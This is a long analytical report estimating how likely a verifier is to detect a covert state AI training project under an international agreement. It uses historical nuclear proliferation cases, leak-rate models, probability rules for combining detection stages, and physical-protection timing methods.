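| Iran's Fordow enrichment plant | 2007 (disputed) | Before 2009 | 2009 | 2 | Under construction | US, British and French intelligence |
| North Korea's Yongbyon enrichment plant | 2009 | 2002, of enrichment in general | 2010 | 1.5 | Apparently running | North Korea showed it to visitors |

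Outsiders found six of the eight programmes before they could produce what the state wanted. However, inspectors found Iraq's enrichment plants only because Iraq had lost a war, and South Africa went on to build six bombs after satellites spotted its test site in the Kalahari desert. Libya, al-Kibar, Natanz and Fordow are the only cases in which ordinary intelligence work exposed the programme and the state then failed to secretly get what it wanted.

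The search for al-Kibar, Syria's secret reactor, shows that years can pass between suspecting a hidden programme and finding it. According to *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), American intelligence had signs from about 2001 that North Korean nuclear specialists were working with senior Syrians. By 2003 analysts thought the work was probably nuclear, but they did not know where it was. In 2005 they got signs of a project in the Dayr az Zawr region. They searched satellite images of the region and found a large unidentified building near the Euphrates.

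Analysts could not tell from satellite images that a building in Syria was a nuclear reactor, because Syria had covered the reactor hall with light walls and a false roof, and the building had no visible cooling system or large power supply. Its shape would have revealed its purpose during construction, but the only good older image showed it after the exterior was complete. In spring 2007 the analysts obtained dozens of photographs taken on the ground, some inside the building, and matched the windows, doors and ducts to the satellite images. Israel bombed the reactor that September, before Syria had loaded any fuel. Sanger and Broad report in *Pentagon Study Finds Agencies Ill Equipped to Detect Foreign Nuclear Efforts* that American officials had first learned of the reactor from Israel.

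Intelligence services knew where the Fordow site was well before they were sure what it was. *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009) says they were looking for a second secret plant because inspectors were already watching the first one at Natanz. They found a tunnel complex near the city of Qom and watched it for several years. They did not have high confidence that it was an enrichment plant until 2009, according to *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility*, which also gives their assessment that Iran could not start enriching there before 2010. The Arms Control Association's *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed* recounts that Iran then learned that others knew about the site and reported it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) before those others could make it public.

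Iraq's nuclear weapons programme shows that a big project can stay hidden. Davis and Kay estimate in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that it employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and may have cost $5–10 billion between 1981 and 1991. The IAEA was inspecting Iraq's declared nuclear sites throughout. In a study described in a Wilson Center collection, the CIA found "no hard evidence" that Iraq was set on getting a bomb, though it thought a bomb would suit Iraq's ambitions.

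When war broke out in 1991, Iraq had eight of its larger uranium separators in limited operation at one site. The Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile* reports that Iraq said it had produced about 1.3 kg of uranium at two sites, all enriched far below the level a bomb needs. Davis and Kay estimated that Iraq was 18–30 months from having enough material for a bomb. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium* reports that the programme was expected to produce large amounts by the mid-1990s. Without the war, Iraq might well have produced enough for a bomb.

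Routine inspections did not expose any of these programmes. Baker found four states where the IAEA had investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it used special powers it gained from the war.

### Turning the cases into a hazard rate

A hazard rate is the chance of detection per year for a project that is still hidden. The simplest way to estimate it from past cases is

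hazard rate = detections ÷ programme-years at risk,

where each programme counts as at risk for every year in which it existed and outsiders had not yet found it. The eight programmes in the table add up to 46 such years. Outsiders detected six of them. Iraq and North Korea add years to the total but no detections, because a war ended the secrecy in Iraq and North Korea ended it by choice. The rate is therefore

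6 ÷ 46 ≈ 0.13 per year.

If that rate applied throughout the example project's 27 months, the verifier would have about a one in four chance of detecting it. The rate is very uncertain, even if the cases are representative, because it is based on only six detections. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.28. Counting Iraq and North Korea as detections would raise the rate to 0.17.

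In the stage estimates, 51 of every 100 projects are detected during the 15 months of construction and power supply. That is a rate of about 0.57 per year, more than four times the historical rate.

Part of the difference comes from when the count of time begins. Libya spent years buying parts, and the Soviet programme used laboratories with an innocent explanation, while the stage estimates for those 15 months concern a large building under construction. Natanz, Fordow, al-Kibar and the North Korean plant are more comparable cases. Outsiders detected three of these four in a combined 11 years, a rate of 0.27 a year. That is about half the 0.57 in the stage estimates, although three detections are too few to rule out the higher rate. The stage estimates are probably too high unless a large AI site is about twice as easy to find as a secret nuclear one.

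### Why the historical rate could be wrong

Programmes that nobody ever found are missing from the table, which makes the rate too high. If there were three such programmes, each hidden for ten years, the rate would fall from 0.13 to 0.08. Baker gives reasons to think that few nuclear programmes have stayed secret. A state that wants a bomb for deterrence or prestige has to let others know about it, and new leaders often reveal what their predecessors hid. Of the ten states widely thought to have acquired nuclear weapons, only Israel and South Africa were slow to announce it. Programmes that a state abandoned early are more likely to be missing. Baker mentions that the IAEA failed to notice nuclear weapons research in Yugoslavia and purchases by South Korea.

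The start dates are open to dispute. American officials said Iran began building Fordow before March 2007. But IPS reports that the head of Iran's nuclear agency said the agency took over an old ammunition dump there in 2008 and only then began the enrichment plant. Depending on who is right, Fordow was hidden for between one and three years, which would put the rate for the four buildings between 0.25 and 0.30. What counts as the start can matter more. American officials thought Syria and North Korea had probably begun cooperating by 1997, four years before construction began at al-Kibar.

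Governments also tend to wait a long time before revealing what they know, which makes the rate too low. American officials waited more than seven months after the bombing of al-Kibar to describe it publicly, partly because they feared that Syria would feel pressure to retaliate. Baker finds it more convincing that American intelligence had already tipped off the IAEA about Natanz, which many people believe an Iranian dissident group revealed. If intelligence services had identified each of the six detected programmes a year before the date used in the table, the rate would be 0.15.

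Dates of first suspicion can also be too early, because a hint that looks obvious in hindsight may have meant little to the analyst who first read it. The officials who described al-Kibar said that information they acquired in 2001 helped them make sense of older reports they had not fully understood when they collected them.

Most of these states were already under suspicion, and intelligence services had put a lot of effort into watching them. Even with that effort, the Pentagon study that Sanger and Broad describe concluded that the abilities needed to find undeclared facilities were "either inadequate, or more often, do not exist". A programme in a state that nobody suspected might stay hidden for longer.

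The cases may also be a poor guide to what a stronger treaty could achieve. After the failure in Iraq, the IAEA gained wider rights of access under agreements called Additional Protocols. Baker knows of no major failure under them, but also of no state that has tried to build or run a secret fuel plant while one was in force. Historians can't fill many of these gaps now. The foreword to Kelley (2023), a report by an inspector who took part in the weapons inspections in South Africa, Iraq and Libya, warns that the experience from all three is poorly preserved.

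### How likely somebody is to talk

The stages of a project leave different physical traces, but a member of staff can reveal it at any time. The best-known attempt to calculate this risk comes from Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, a paper written to show that conspiracies such as a faked moon landing would need too many people to stay secret. The model assumes that each person who knows the secret has the same small chance of exposing it each year, on purpose or by accident, and that one leak is enough. In its simplest form,

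chance of exposure = 1 − exp(−φNt),

where N is the number of people, t is the time in years and φ is the leak rate per person per year. (Grimes calls this per-person rate *p*.)

Grimes estimated the rate from three American secrets that insiders exposed. For each, he assumed the chance of exposure had reached 50% by the time the secret came out.

| Secret | People assumed to know | Years | Fitted rate per person per year |
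|---|---|---|---|
| The National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ |
| The Tuskegee study, which withheld treatment from men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Faulty forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ |

The highest rate is 60 times the lowest, so the model gives very different answers for the example project's 27 months:

| People who know | Chance of exposure at the lowest rate | Chance of exposure at the highest rate |
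|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5% | 24% |
| 5,000 | 4.5% | 94% |

Grimes's full formula gives 23% and 80% in the right-hand column. It treats the chance of at least one leak in a year as a yearly rate, so its rate, unlike the simpler formula's, can never exceed one per year however many people know.

The published paper contained a mathematical mistake. In one of its graphs, the chance that a secret had already come out fell as the conspirators died. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, pointed out that this is impossible, because an exposed conspiracy cannot become secret again. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk over time as the number of conspirators changes. The results for a constant number of conspirators did not change.

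The correction matters for the example project because its staff would grow and shrink. Suppose 200 people know about the chip purchases for nine months, 1,500 work on the building and its power supply for the next 15 months, and 500 run the cluster for the last three months. That comes to 2,150 person-years, compared with 11,250 for a constant staff of 5,000. The chance of exposure would be 0.9% at the lowest rate and 41% at the highest. If only one builder in ten knew what the building was for, the total would fall to about 460 person-years, and the chances to 0.2% and 11%. Hiding the building's purpose from most builders would protect the project more than any plausible reduction in the number of researchers.

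### How far to trust the leak model

Hagen (2022) argues in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that three such different cases can't support a general rate. For example, the Tuskegee researchers published their results in medical journals, while Edward Snowden took great personal risks to reveal PRISM. All three secrets also eventually came out. Leaving out secrets that nobody has exposed makes the fitted rates too high, just as leaving out undiscovered programmes distorts the historical hazard rate.

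Grimes's estimates of how many people knew each secret introduce an error in the opposite direction. He counted every employee of the National Security Agency as knowing about PRISM, but Robbins thinks the real figure could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If 300 people knew, the fitted rate would be 100 times higher, and a project with 500 people would have a 37% chance of exposure in 27 months instead of 0.5%. Grimes deliberately chose high numbers to favour the conspirators, and he expects the true rate for most conspiracies to be well above his lowest one. Grimes (2021) applied that lowest rate to new examples in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, so that paper adds no evidence about what the rate is.

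The assumption that everyone is equally likely to talk is also unrealistic. A state can pick loyal people, pay them well, watch them and threaten their families. Ross, in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, notes that arguments of this kind cannot rule out a small conspiracy that never has to recruit anyone else. Under the model, a project that could run with 50 carefully chosen insiders, and contractors who believed a cover story, would be unlikely to be exposed even at the highest leak rate.

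Iraq's programme allows a rough test of the fitted rates. If an average of 9,000 people (a third of Davis and Kay's total) worked on it over the ten years, they put in 90,000 person-years. At Grimes's highest rate, there should have been about 22 leaks, each big enough to expose the programme. At his lowest rate, the chance of at least one such leak was 31%. Since no leak exposed the enrichment effort before the war, the highest rate looks far too high for a police state, unless very few of the staff understood what they were working on.

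After the war, the rate jumped, because people who had kept quiet for years now had somewhere to go and less to fear. *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* reports that at least three officials with detailed knowledge of the programme fled to allied intelligence agencies in the months after the fighting ended. One of them told inspectors which building, and even which room, held the nuclear documents. If all three were among the 7,000 scientists and left within seven months, the yearly rate was about 7 × 10⁻⁴ per scientist, nearly three times Grimes's highest figure.

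A leak also doesn't always lead to detection. Hagen points out that confessions often fail to persuade anyone, because many people make false ones. But a verifier doesn't need to convince the public at first. If an engineer gives a foreign intelligence service an address, its analysts can check it.

### Getting more people to talk

A verifier can try to raise the leak rate. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work among their six layers of verification. They consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, unlike most of the technical layers. A verifier could give staff a secure, private way to report violations and encourage them to use it by offering money and asylum for the whole family.

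Nobody knows how well this would work. Baker and colleagues say it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. If it raised the leak rate to ten times Grimes's lowest figure, the chance of exposing a project with 5,000 people over 27 months would rise from 4.5% to 37%. With 500 people, it would rise only from 0.5% to 4.5%. The best targets are therefore probably electricians, cooling engineers and shipping agents, because they are numerous and hard for the state to vet. The verifier would need to teach them what a disguised AI site looks like.

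Informants need protection from other governments too. Hansen's *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation* (2011) describes how the CIA reportedly recruited a Swiss businessman in 2000 to track the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who sold nuclear technology. The businessman and his associates supplied information that helped lead to the seizure of centrifuge parts bound for Libya, but Swiss authorities later arrested them for illegal exports. A treaty could bar its members from prosecuting people who had helped the verifier.

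Interviews can reveal contradictions between people's accounts. If inspectors questioned 20 insiders and each had an independent 5% chance of revealing something useful, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did. In practice, the state would coach everyone to tell the same story. Inspectors also have to know whom to interview, so interviews work better at declared data centres than in a search for a secret one. Inspectors could still talk to staff at utilities and equipment suppliers, and ask where engineers who had left declared AI companies were now working. Baker and colleagues mention that better lie detectors might help, but warn that governments could abuse them.

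More informants would also mean more false reports. Hansen recalls the source known as "Curve Ball", who claimed to have conclusive evidence of Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. The United States used his claims at the United Nations in 2003 without resolving its doubts about him. False reports about a building are easier to detect. Analysts could check an informant's account of a disguised data centre against satellite images and electricity records, as they compared the photographs of al-Kibar with overhead images.

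### Whether AI projects are easier to find than nuclear ones

A large AI site is more conspicuous than most of the nuclear facilities in the table. Analysts could not identify al-Kibar from above because they saw no large power supply or cooling system, and the example project needs both. The project's supply chain is also narrower, because almost all advanced AI chips come from one manufacturer, while Khan's customers could buy parts from many workshops in several countries. Commercial satellites photograph the world far more often than they did when Syria was building its reactor, and software can now search the images. An AI project may also have more trouble keeping its staff quiet, since skilled AI researchers can find well-paid work abroad if they manage to leave.

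Other differences make an AI project harder to find. A state has few innocent reasons to build a reactor in a remote valley, but a covert data centre would look like thousands of lawful data centres and factories. Nuclear work also leaves physical evidence. Baker reports that IAEA inspectors found particles of processed uranium at three suspected sites in Iran, and that an international network of sensors detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. AI chips would leave no similar trace in a building once removed, and a training run causes no explosion for sensors to detect.

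Intelligence services have also spent decades learning which nuclear equipment and scientists to watch, but only a few years doing the same for AI. A state would not always have to reveal a secret model to benefit from it, whereas a nuclear deterrent works only if others know about it. More AI projects than nuclear ones might therefore stay hidden permanently.

The example project would also be short. Applying the hazard rate to fewer years accounts for this, but only if detection is as likely in the first year as in the sixth. At al-Kibar, analysts collected hints for about four years before they had a region to search. A 27-month project might finish while the verifier was still putting such hints together.

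A single site that draws 130 MW is probably easier to find than a nuclear programme, despite their other differences, because of its power supply and cooling plant. A reasonable hazard rate is 0.35 per year, with a range from 0.2 to 0.6. This is between the 0.27 for the four nuclear buildings and the 0.57 from the construction and power estimates. If the project used twenty small sites instead, it would lose most of what makes it easier to find, and the rate of 0.13 from all eight cases would be a better guide.

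## Combining the stage estimates into one probability

The hazard rate from past weapons programmes covers the search for a secret project as a whole, while the stage estimates divide it into four stages. To finish its training run in secret, a project has to get through all four undetected, so multiplying its chances of getting through each one gives its chance of staying hidden. The result depends heavily on whether a project that escapes detection at one stage is likely to escape it at the next.

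### The product rule

Suppose 1,000 states each attempted the example project, and the verifier detected 30% of them while they were acquiring chips. That would leave 700 hidden. If it then detected 35% of those 700 during construction, it would catch another 245 and leave 455. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the stage detection probabilities,

chance of staying hidden = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × …,

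and the cumulative detection probability is one minus this product.

The rule is exact if each p is the chance of detecting a project that has stayed hidden up to that stage. The stages don't have to be independent, because the number of projects left after a stage equals the number that entered it times the share that got through. For example, if only highly skilled smugglers get past the chip stage, the rule still holds as long as the p for construction is the chance of catching those smugglers.

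The table applies the rule to one plausible set of values.

| Stage | Assumed detection probability | Still hidden afterwards, out of 1,000 | Detected so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip acquisition | 0.30 | 700 | 30% |
| Construction | 0.35 | 455 | 55% |
| Power supply | 0.20 | 364 | 64% |
| Training | 0.15 | 309 | 69% |
| Model use | 0.40 | 186 | 81% |

The verifier detects 69% of projects before the training run finishes and 81% at some point. Adding the first four probabilities would give 100%, but this is wrong because the later percentages are not shares of all 1,000 projects.

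All five values lie within the ranges estimated for the separate stages, though they are not the central estimates. The value for power is set cautiously below the central estimate of 30% because the power and construction stages share evidence. The value for model use is higher than the 25% estimated for the first year because it covers the whole time the state uses the model. At a constant rate, a 25% chance of detection in the first year would grow to 40% after about 21 months.

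These choices make little difference to the probability of detection before completion. The central estimates of 25%, 30%, 30% and 12% give 68%, and including the 25% for the first year of use raises the total to 76%.

The state's choices matter more. If it had stockpiled its chips before the agreement, the first probability might be 6% instead of 30%, and the verifier would detect 58% of projects before completion. If the state also split the project among twenty sites, and the chance of detection were 20% during construction and 15% during the power stage, the share detected would fall to 46%.

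### The same rule in continuous time

A stage is a rather coarse unit, since construction alone lasts nine months. For a finer calculation, divide the project's life into short steps. If the hazard rate is h per year, the chance of detection in a step that lasts a small fraction of a year is about h times that fraction. Multiplying together the chances of getting through every step, and making the steps ever shorter, turns the product into an exponential:

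cumulative detection probability = 1 − exp(−H),

where H is the total hazard, the sum of each hazard rate multiplied by the number of years it lasts.

A stage detection probability p corresponds to a total hazard of −ln(1 − p). For the chip stage this is 0.36, spread over three-quarters of a year, so the hazard rate is 0.48 per year. The hazard rates for construction, power supply and training are 0.57, 0.45 and 0.65 per year. Training has the lowest detection probability of the four stages but the highest hazard rate, because it lasts only three months. The four total hazards add up to 1.17, so the overall probability of detection is 1 − exp(−1.17), which is again 69%.

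The continuous version gives the probability of detection by any date. By month 12, a third of the way through construction, the verifier would have detected 39% of projects. This assumes a constant detection rate within each stage, which is only roughly true because the most revealing equipment arrives near the end of construction.

The method also accounts for delays and overlapping stages. If the training run took six months instead of three at the same hazard rate, its total hazard would double and the verifier would detect 74% of projects before completion. If the state bought chips and built the site at the same time, the two hazard rates would add together during the overlap. The project would finish sooner, but its total hazard would stay the same as long as neither activity became quicker or easier to hide.

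The assumed values give a 69% chance of detection before completion, equivalent to an average hazard rate of 0.52 per year over 27 months. Past weapons programmes suggested about 0.35 for a large single site. At that rate, the verifier would detect 55% of projects before completion, and the range of 0.2 to 0.6 gives 36% to 74%. The 69% is near the top of that range. One possible reason is that the stage estimates don't fully allow for the fact that projects still undetected tend to be better at hiding.

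### When the estimates were made separately

Different specialists often estimate different stages. A customs expert might estimate that investigators would notice 30% of all illicit chip purchases, while a satellite team finds 35% of a sample of disguised buildings. The satellite team's sample was not limited to buildings whose owners had already evaded customs, so its 35% is a share of all projects. Multiplying the two escape rates, 70% and 65%, is right only if the stages are independent, meaning that escaping one check does not change the chance of escaping the other.

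If the first four assumed values were separate estimates of this kind and nobody knew how they were related, the verifier could detect anywhere from 35% to 100% of projects before completion. The figure would be 35% if the satellite team caught 350 of the 1,000 projects and the other checks caught only projects among those 350. It would be 100% if the four checks caught 300, 350, 200 and 150 projects with no overlap, since those numbers add up to 1,000.

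*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on certifying the reliability of AI agents, proves the general limits, known as Fréchet bounds, on the chance of getting past every check. This chance is at most the chance of getting past the hardest check. It is at least the sum of the separate chances minus (n − 1), where n is the number of checks, or zero if that is negative. The example project's chances of getting past its four checks are 0.70, 0.65, 0.80 and 0.85, so its chance of getting past all of them is at most 0.65 and at least 3.00 − 3, which is zero.

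The top of this range is hard to believe because it would require every project to hide three stages well and exactly one badly. If escaping the earlier checks never makes a project easier to catch later, the estimate that assumes independence becomes the maximum and the range narrows to 35–69%. That range is still wide, so a verifier needs some idea of how strongly detection at one stage depends on detection at the others.

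*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) uses a measured correlation in an example with two steps in an AI security system that each fail 5% of the time. If the failures were independent, at least one step would fail in 9.75% of cases. With the measured correlation, the figure was 8.33%, about 15% lower, while the chance that both would fail was 6.7 times higher. Similarly, correlated checks catch fewer hidden projects in total than independent checks would, because more of the projects are caught by both.

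The figures in that example imply a correlation of about 0.3. If detection at the chip stage and detection during construction had the same correlation, the verifier would detect 48% of projects in at least one stage instead of 55%. The loss is modest, but nobody has measured the correlation for covert AI projects, and it could be much higher.

The estimates for the power and training stages already account for some of this, because they treat suspected and unnoticed projects separately. But the construction estimate does not account for the skill of projects that have obtained 100,000 chips unnoticed.

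### Careless and careful projects

Projects that survive the early stages are harder to catch later because the careless ones tend to be caught first. Suppose half of all covert projects are careless, with a 50% chance of detection at each of four stages, and half are careful, with a 5% chance at each stage. The verifier would catch 94% of the careless projects and 19% of the careful ones, or 56% overall. Using only the average stage probability of 27.5% and assuming the stages are independent would give an estimate of 72%.

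The average chance of detection is right for the first stage but too high for later stages, because by then the verifier has caught many of the careless projects.

| Stage | Careful share of projects entering the stage | Detection probability for those projects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 27.5% |
| 2 | 66% | 20.5% |
| 3 | 78% | 14.8% |
| 4 | 87% | 10.7% |

Applying the product rule to the last column gives the correct answer, 56%. A project that survives all four stages has a 93% probability of being a careful one.

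The drop between the first two stages is a rough guide to how much the construction estimate might need to change. If that estimate fell in the same proportion, from 35% to 26%, the verifier would detect 65% of the example projects before completion instead of 69%.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* expresses the difference between the true probability and the one calculated by assuming independence as a covariance, a measure of how much two things vary together. The chance that two safeguards both fail is the product of their separate chances of failing plus the covariance. With a mix of careless and careful projects, the covariance between any two stages is 0.225², or about 0.05. The chance of getting past both stages is therefore 0.725² + 0.05, or 58%, compared with 53% if the stages were independent.

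Adding more stages of the same kind helps less than the independent calculation suggests. Eight stages would catch 67% of the mixed group, compared with 92% if the stages were independent. By then almost all the careless projects have been caught, and each new stage catches only 5% of the remaining careful ones. Kimpson and colleagues found the same limit when they simulated a day of power metering, which left 13% of the best-disguised training runs undetected.

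The verifier would gain more from getting better at catching careful projects than careless ones. Raising the chance of catching a careless project at each stage from 50% to 90% would raise the overall detection probability from 56% to only 59%. Raising the chance of catching a careful project at each stage from 5% to 15% would raise it to 71%. Testing a new method on careless projects can therefore make it look much more useful than it is.

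A long search that finds nothing is also weaker evidence of compliance than the 69% figure suggests. Suppose the verifier initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a state is running the example project. If the search would have detected 69% of such projects by month 27, the verifier's estimate should fall to about 3% when it finds nothing. If the search would have detected 35%, the estimate should fall only to about 7%.

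When a search finds nothing, it may be best to look somewhere else. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996), an introduction to B. O. Koopman's mathematics of search planning, observes that people looking for lost keys start with the most likely place and begin to doubt it when they find nothing, a habit that search theory supports. A verifier that finds nothing in its satellite images might have analysts check old factories instead of new buildings, or spend more on informants.

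### Why several checks fail together

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* raises the possibility that several imperfect methods could work like slices of Swiss cheese, with the strengths of one covering the weaknesses of another. This works only if the methods have different weaknesses. A covert project has one government behind it, and its opponents may have only a few ways of looking for it, so the methods will probably share some weaknesses.

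The same security service would probably run the concealment at every stage, choosing the front companies, vetting the builders, writing the cover story and deciding what the electricity company records. The probabilities of detection at all four stages are therefore lower if the service is good at this work and higher if it is corrupt or overstretched. This is the most direct reason to expect a mixture of careful and careless projects.

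One mistaken belief can also mislead the verifier's analysts at several stages. If they wrongly believe that a state has no interest in training large models, they may blame smugglers for a missing shipment and assume that a large cooling plant serves a chemical works. Having two teams would not help much if both held that belief.

Software engineers have tried to make programs more reliable by writing several versions of them. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents, recounts that Knight and Leveson studied 27 versions written independently to the same specification and found that they failed together far more often than independence would predict. Later theory explained that some inputs are harder than others, so programs can fail on the same ones without sharing any code. Similarly, a well-disguised data centre is hard for every analyst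 to identify, so analysts who work separately can all miss it.

Reliability engineers describe how often safeguards fail together with a beta factor, the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. Suppose two checks each catch 90% of violations, as Baker thought some layers of chip tracking might. If the checks failed independently, only 1% of violations would get past both. With a beta factor of one half, a common cause would defeat both checks in 5% of cases, and a total of about 5.3% of violations would get through. Adding a third check with the same weakness would still let about 5% through.

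Shared sensors and sources are the easiest cause of joint failures to identify. A single satellite image may be the main evidence for both the building and its substation, so persistent cloud or a covered yard can prevent detection at both stages. Nuclear inspectors also depend on shared sources, in their case tips from intelligence agencies, which seem irreplaceable to Baker. Without those tips, inspectors would have little to use their other powers on.

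Safeguards that seem unrelated can depend on the same earlier step. Baker and colleagues discuss AI chips that would refuse to run forbidden work. For these to work, somebody would first have to find the chip factories, and perhaps the older clusters, probably with satellite images and other non-technical methods. Baker and colleagues therefore consider such chips only a partly independent backup to other layers of verification. For example, an old cluster missed in the original search would not have the restriction installed.

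A verifier can reduce these dependencies with existing methods. It can give one team the images and another the utility records, and have each reach a conclusion before the teams talk to each other. It can also pay for sources that fail for different reasons, such as satellite images, which cloud can block, and interviews with workers, who may be too frightened to talk.

### Joining weak signals

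Analysts are more likely to catch a project if they consider the evidence from every stage together. A project can leave too little evidence at each stage to convince them it exists, yet leave several hints that are convincing together. The product rule can account for this, but only if the probabilities for later stages reflect the evidence the verifier already has.

The standard way to join hints is Bayes' rule in its odds form. For each signal, the analyst estimates how many times likelier it is if a covert project exists than if it does not. This number is the likelihood ratio, L. If the signals are independent,

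odds afterwards = odds beforehand × L₁ × L₂ × L₃.

Suppose the odds that a certain building houses a covert project are 1:100. A server shipment has gone missing nearby, the building has more chillers than its supposed purpose needs, and several AI engineers have moved to the town. Each signal is four times as likely if the project exists as if it doesn't. After one signal the odds are 4:100, a probability of about 4%. After two they are 16:100, or 14%. After all three they are 64:100, or 39%.

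The same calculation works with a large number of buildings. Suppose there are 1,000 covert sites and 100,000 innocent ones, and each of three signals appears independently at 40% of the covert sites and 10% of the innocent ones. All three would appear at 64 covert sites and 100 innocent ones. An inspector who visited those 164 buildings would find a covert project in 39% of them, compared with 1% of all the buildings.

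A probability of 39% is too low to count as detection, because the analysts would still think the building probably had an innocent use. But it is easily high enough to justify ordering sharper images or approaching a possible informant. Baker recommends a similar approach to nuclear verification, in which some methods identify suspect locations and others determine what is there. A fourth independent signal of the same strength would raise the probability to 72%.

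The example also shows a limit of the method. Only 64 of the 1,000 covert sites produce all three signals, so a verifier that required all three would miss the other 936. The verifier should also treat a missing signal as evidence. Each missing signal has a likelihood ratio of two-thirds, since 60% of covert sites and 90% of innocent ones lack it. A site with two of the three signals would have a just under 10% probability of being covert, which might still justify a closer look.

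Independence matters as much between signals as it does between stages. The signals must be independent both among covert sites and among innocent ones. Among innocent sites they can easily be correlated, because a new industrial park, for example, brings shipments, chillers and engineers to the same town. If 1% of innocent buildings showed all three signals, instead of the 0.1% that independence implies, the combined likelihood ratio would fall from 64 to 6.4, and the probability from 39% to 6%.

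The estimate for the power stage gives an idea of how much a good file helps detection. With its list of suspects, the verifier would detect 21 or 22 of the 70 projects still hidden after construction, compared with only 14 if it had no list and each project had the 20% chance of detection that applies to unnoticed projects.

Projects that get through the early stages undetected are more careful, which makes them harder to catch, but the verifier also knows more about them, which makes them easier to catch. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. For a single 130 MW site they may roughly cancel out, since even a careful project has to install a lot of visible equipment. For twenty small sites the project's care probably matters more, because each site leaves few clues and analysts may not realise that the clues are connected.

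Combining signals also takes time and cooperation. The customs service may know about the shipment, a satellite company about the chillers, and a university about the engineers. If no one brings these facts together, no one can calculate the combined odds.

### Common mistakes

An analyst can easily count one signal twice. If an image of a new substation contributed to the construction estimate, it can't also count as fresh evidence in the power stage. If the construction estimate already included everything the verifier could learn in the power stage, the analyst would have to drop the power stage's 20%, and the total probability of detection before completion would be 61% instead of 69%. The problem is worse with rumours, because three reports may all come from the same trader. In that case, the probability in the three-signal example would be 4%, not 39%.

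Treating repeated images of a site as independent can also overstate the chance of detection. Suppose one image has a 30% chance of revealing a disguised site. Ten independent images would reveal 97% of such sites. But if the chance is 30% because three disguises in ten are poor and the rest are perfect, ten images will still reveal only 30% of the sites.

A second look adds evidence when it measures something new. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's guide, the International Ice Patrol tells icebergs from ships on radar by flying overlapping sweeps, which normally detect each object at least twice. The change in position gives the object's course and speed. For a data centre, an image of the foundations before the roof goes on can add more evidence than ten later images of the finished roof.

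Using success rates from sites that nobody tried to hide would also overstate the chance of detection, although only those sites have much data. Koopmanschap and Barten avoid this by rating hidden and unhidden sites separately. With midpoint estimates for an undisguised data centre, 72.5% during construction and 65% during the power stage, the verifier would appear to detect 94% of projects before completion, but a state evading a treaty would be unlikely to leave its data centre undisguised.

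A single figure such as 69% looks far more certain than it is. The AI Futures Project, which published the Plan A proposal for a deal between the United States and China, estimated a related quantity, the share of the world's AI computing that a competent Chinese effort starting a year before the deal could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Its 80% interval, quoted in a comment on its post *additional research for plan a*, runs from 0.1% to 1.4%, a 14-fold range. In the post, the team says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

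For the example project, the chance of detection before completion is 38% if all four stage estimates are at the bottom of their ranges and 92% if they are all at the top. If the errors in the four estimates were independent, they would partly cancel out, narrowing the range to about 55–85%. They probably aren't independent, since an analyst who overrates satellites will overrate them at every stage. Judging by the historical rate, the true figure could also be lower. A fair estimate is about 69%, with a range from 40% to 85%, before allowing for response time.

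## Whether detection would come early enough to stop the run

The estimate that the verifier would detect 69% of example projects before completion counts detections in month 2 and month 26 equally. If the verifier needs six months to confirm a finding and act on it, a detection in month 26 comes too late to stop the run. So if detections tend to come late, a verifier can fail to stop most projects despite having a high cumulative detection probability.

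### How nuclear guards handle the same problem

People who protect nuclear sites face the same problem over minutes rather than months. An alarm is useless if the guards arrive after the intruder has finished. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) describes a method that Sandia Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, developed for this problem. EASI stands for Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption. The user lists the tasks an intruder has to complete, how long each takes, and the chance of an alarm at each one. The method then gives the chance that guards arrive in time.

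Sasser (1978), in *Users Guide for EASI Graphics*, worked through an example in which a saboteur gets past a fence, a camera and two locked doors. The camera has a 30% chance of detecting the saboteur, each door alarm has a 97% chance, and each alarm has a 90% chance of reaching the guards. The guards therefore have a 99% chance of receiving at least one alarm, but only a 35% chance of interrupting the saboteur. They need about four minutes to arrive, and a saboteur who sets off the first door alarm needs only another 3.6 minutes on average to finish. The chance of interruption would rise to about 88% if the guards arrived in three minutes, or to 75% if the camera's detection rate were 80%.

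The same calculation works for a covert project:

chance of timely detection = sum over all stages of (chance that the first detection happens in that stage) × (chance that the time left exceeds the response time).

*Physical Protection System Design* (Aragon, 2013) defines the critical detection point as the last point at which an alarm still leaves the guards enough time to respond. Better sensors beyond that point don't help the guards arrive in time. The example project finishes in month 27, so if a response takes six months, the critical detection point is month 21.

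### Applying the method to the example project

The table uses the same stage probabilities that gave the 69% result, and assumes that detections are spread evenly within each stage.

| Stage | Months | Chance that the first detection happens here | Share of those detections that leave six months | Timely detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip acquisition | 0–9 | 30.0% | All | 30.0% |
| Construction | 9–18 | 24.5% | All | 24.5% |
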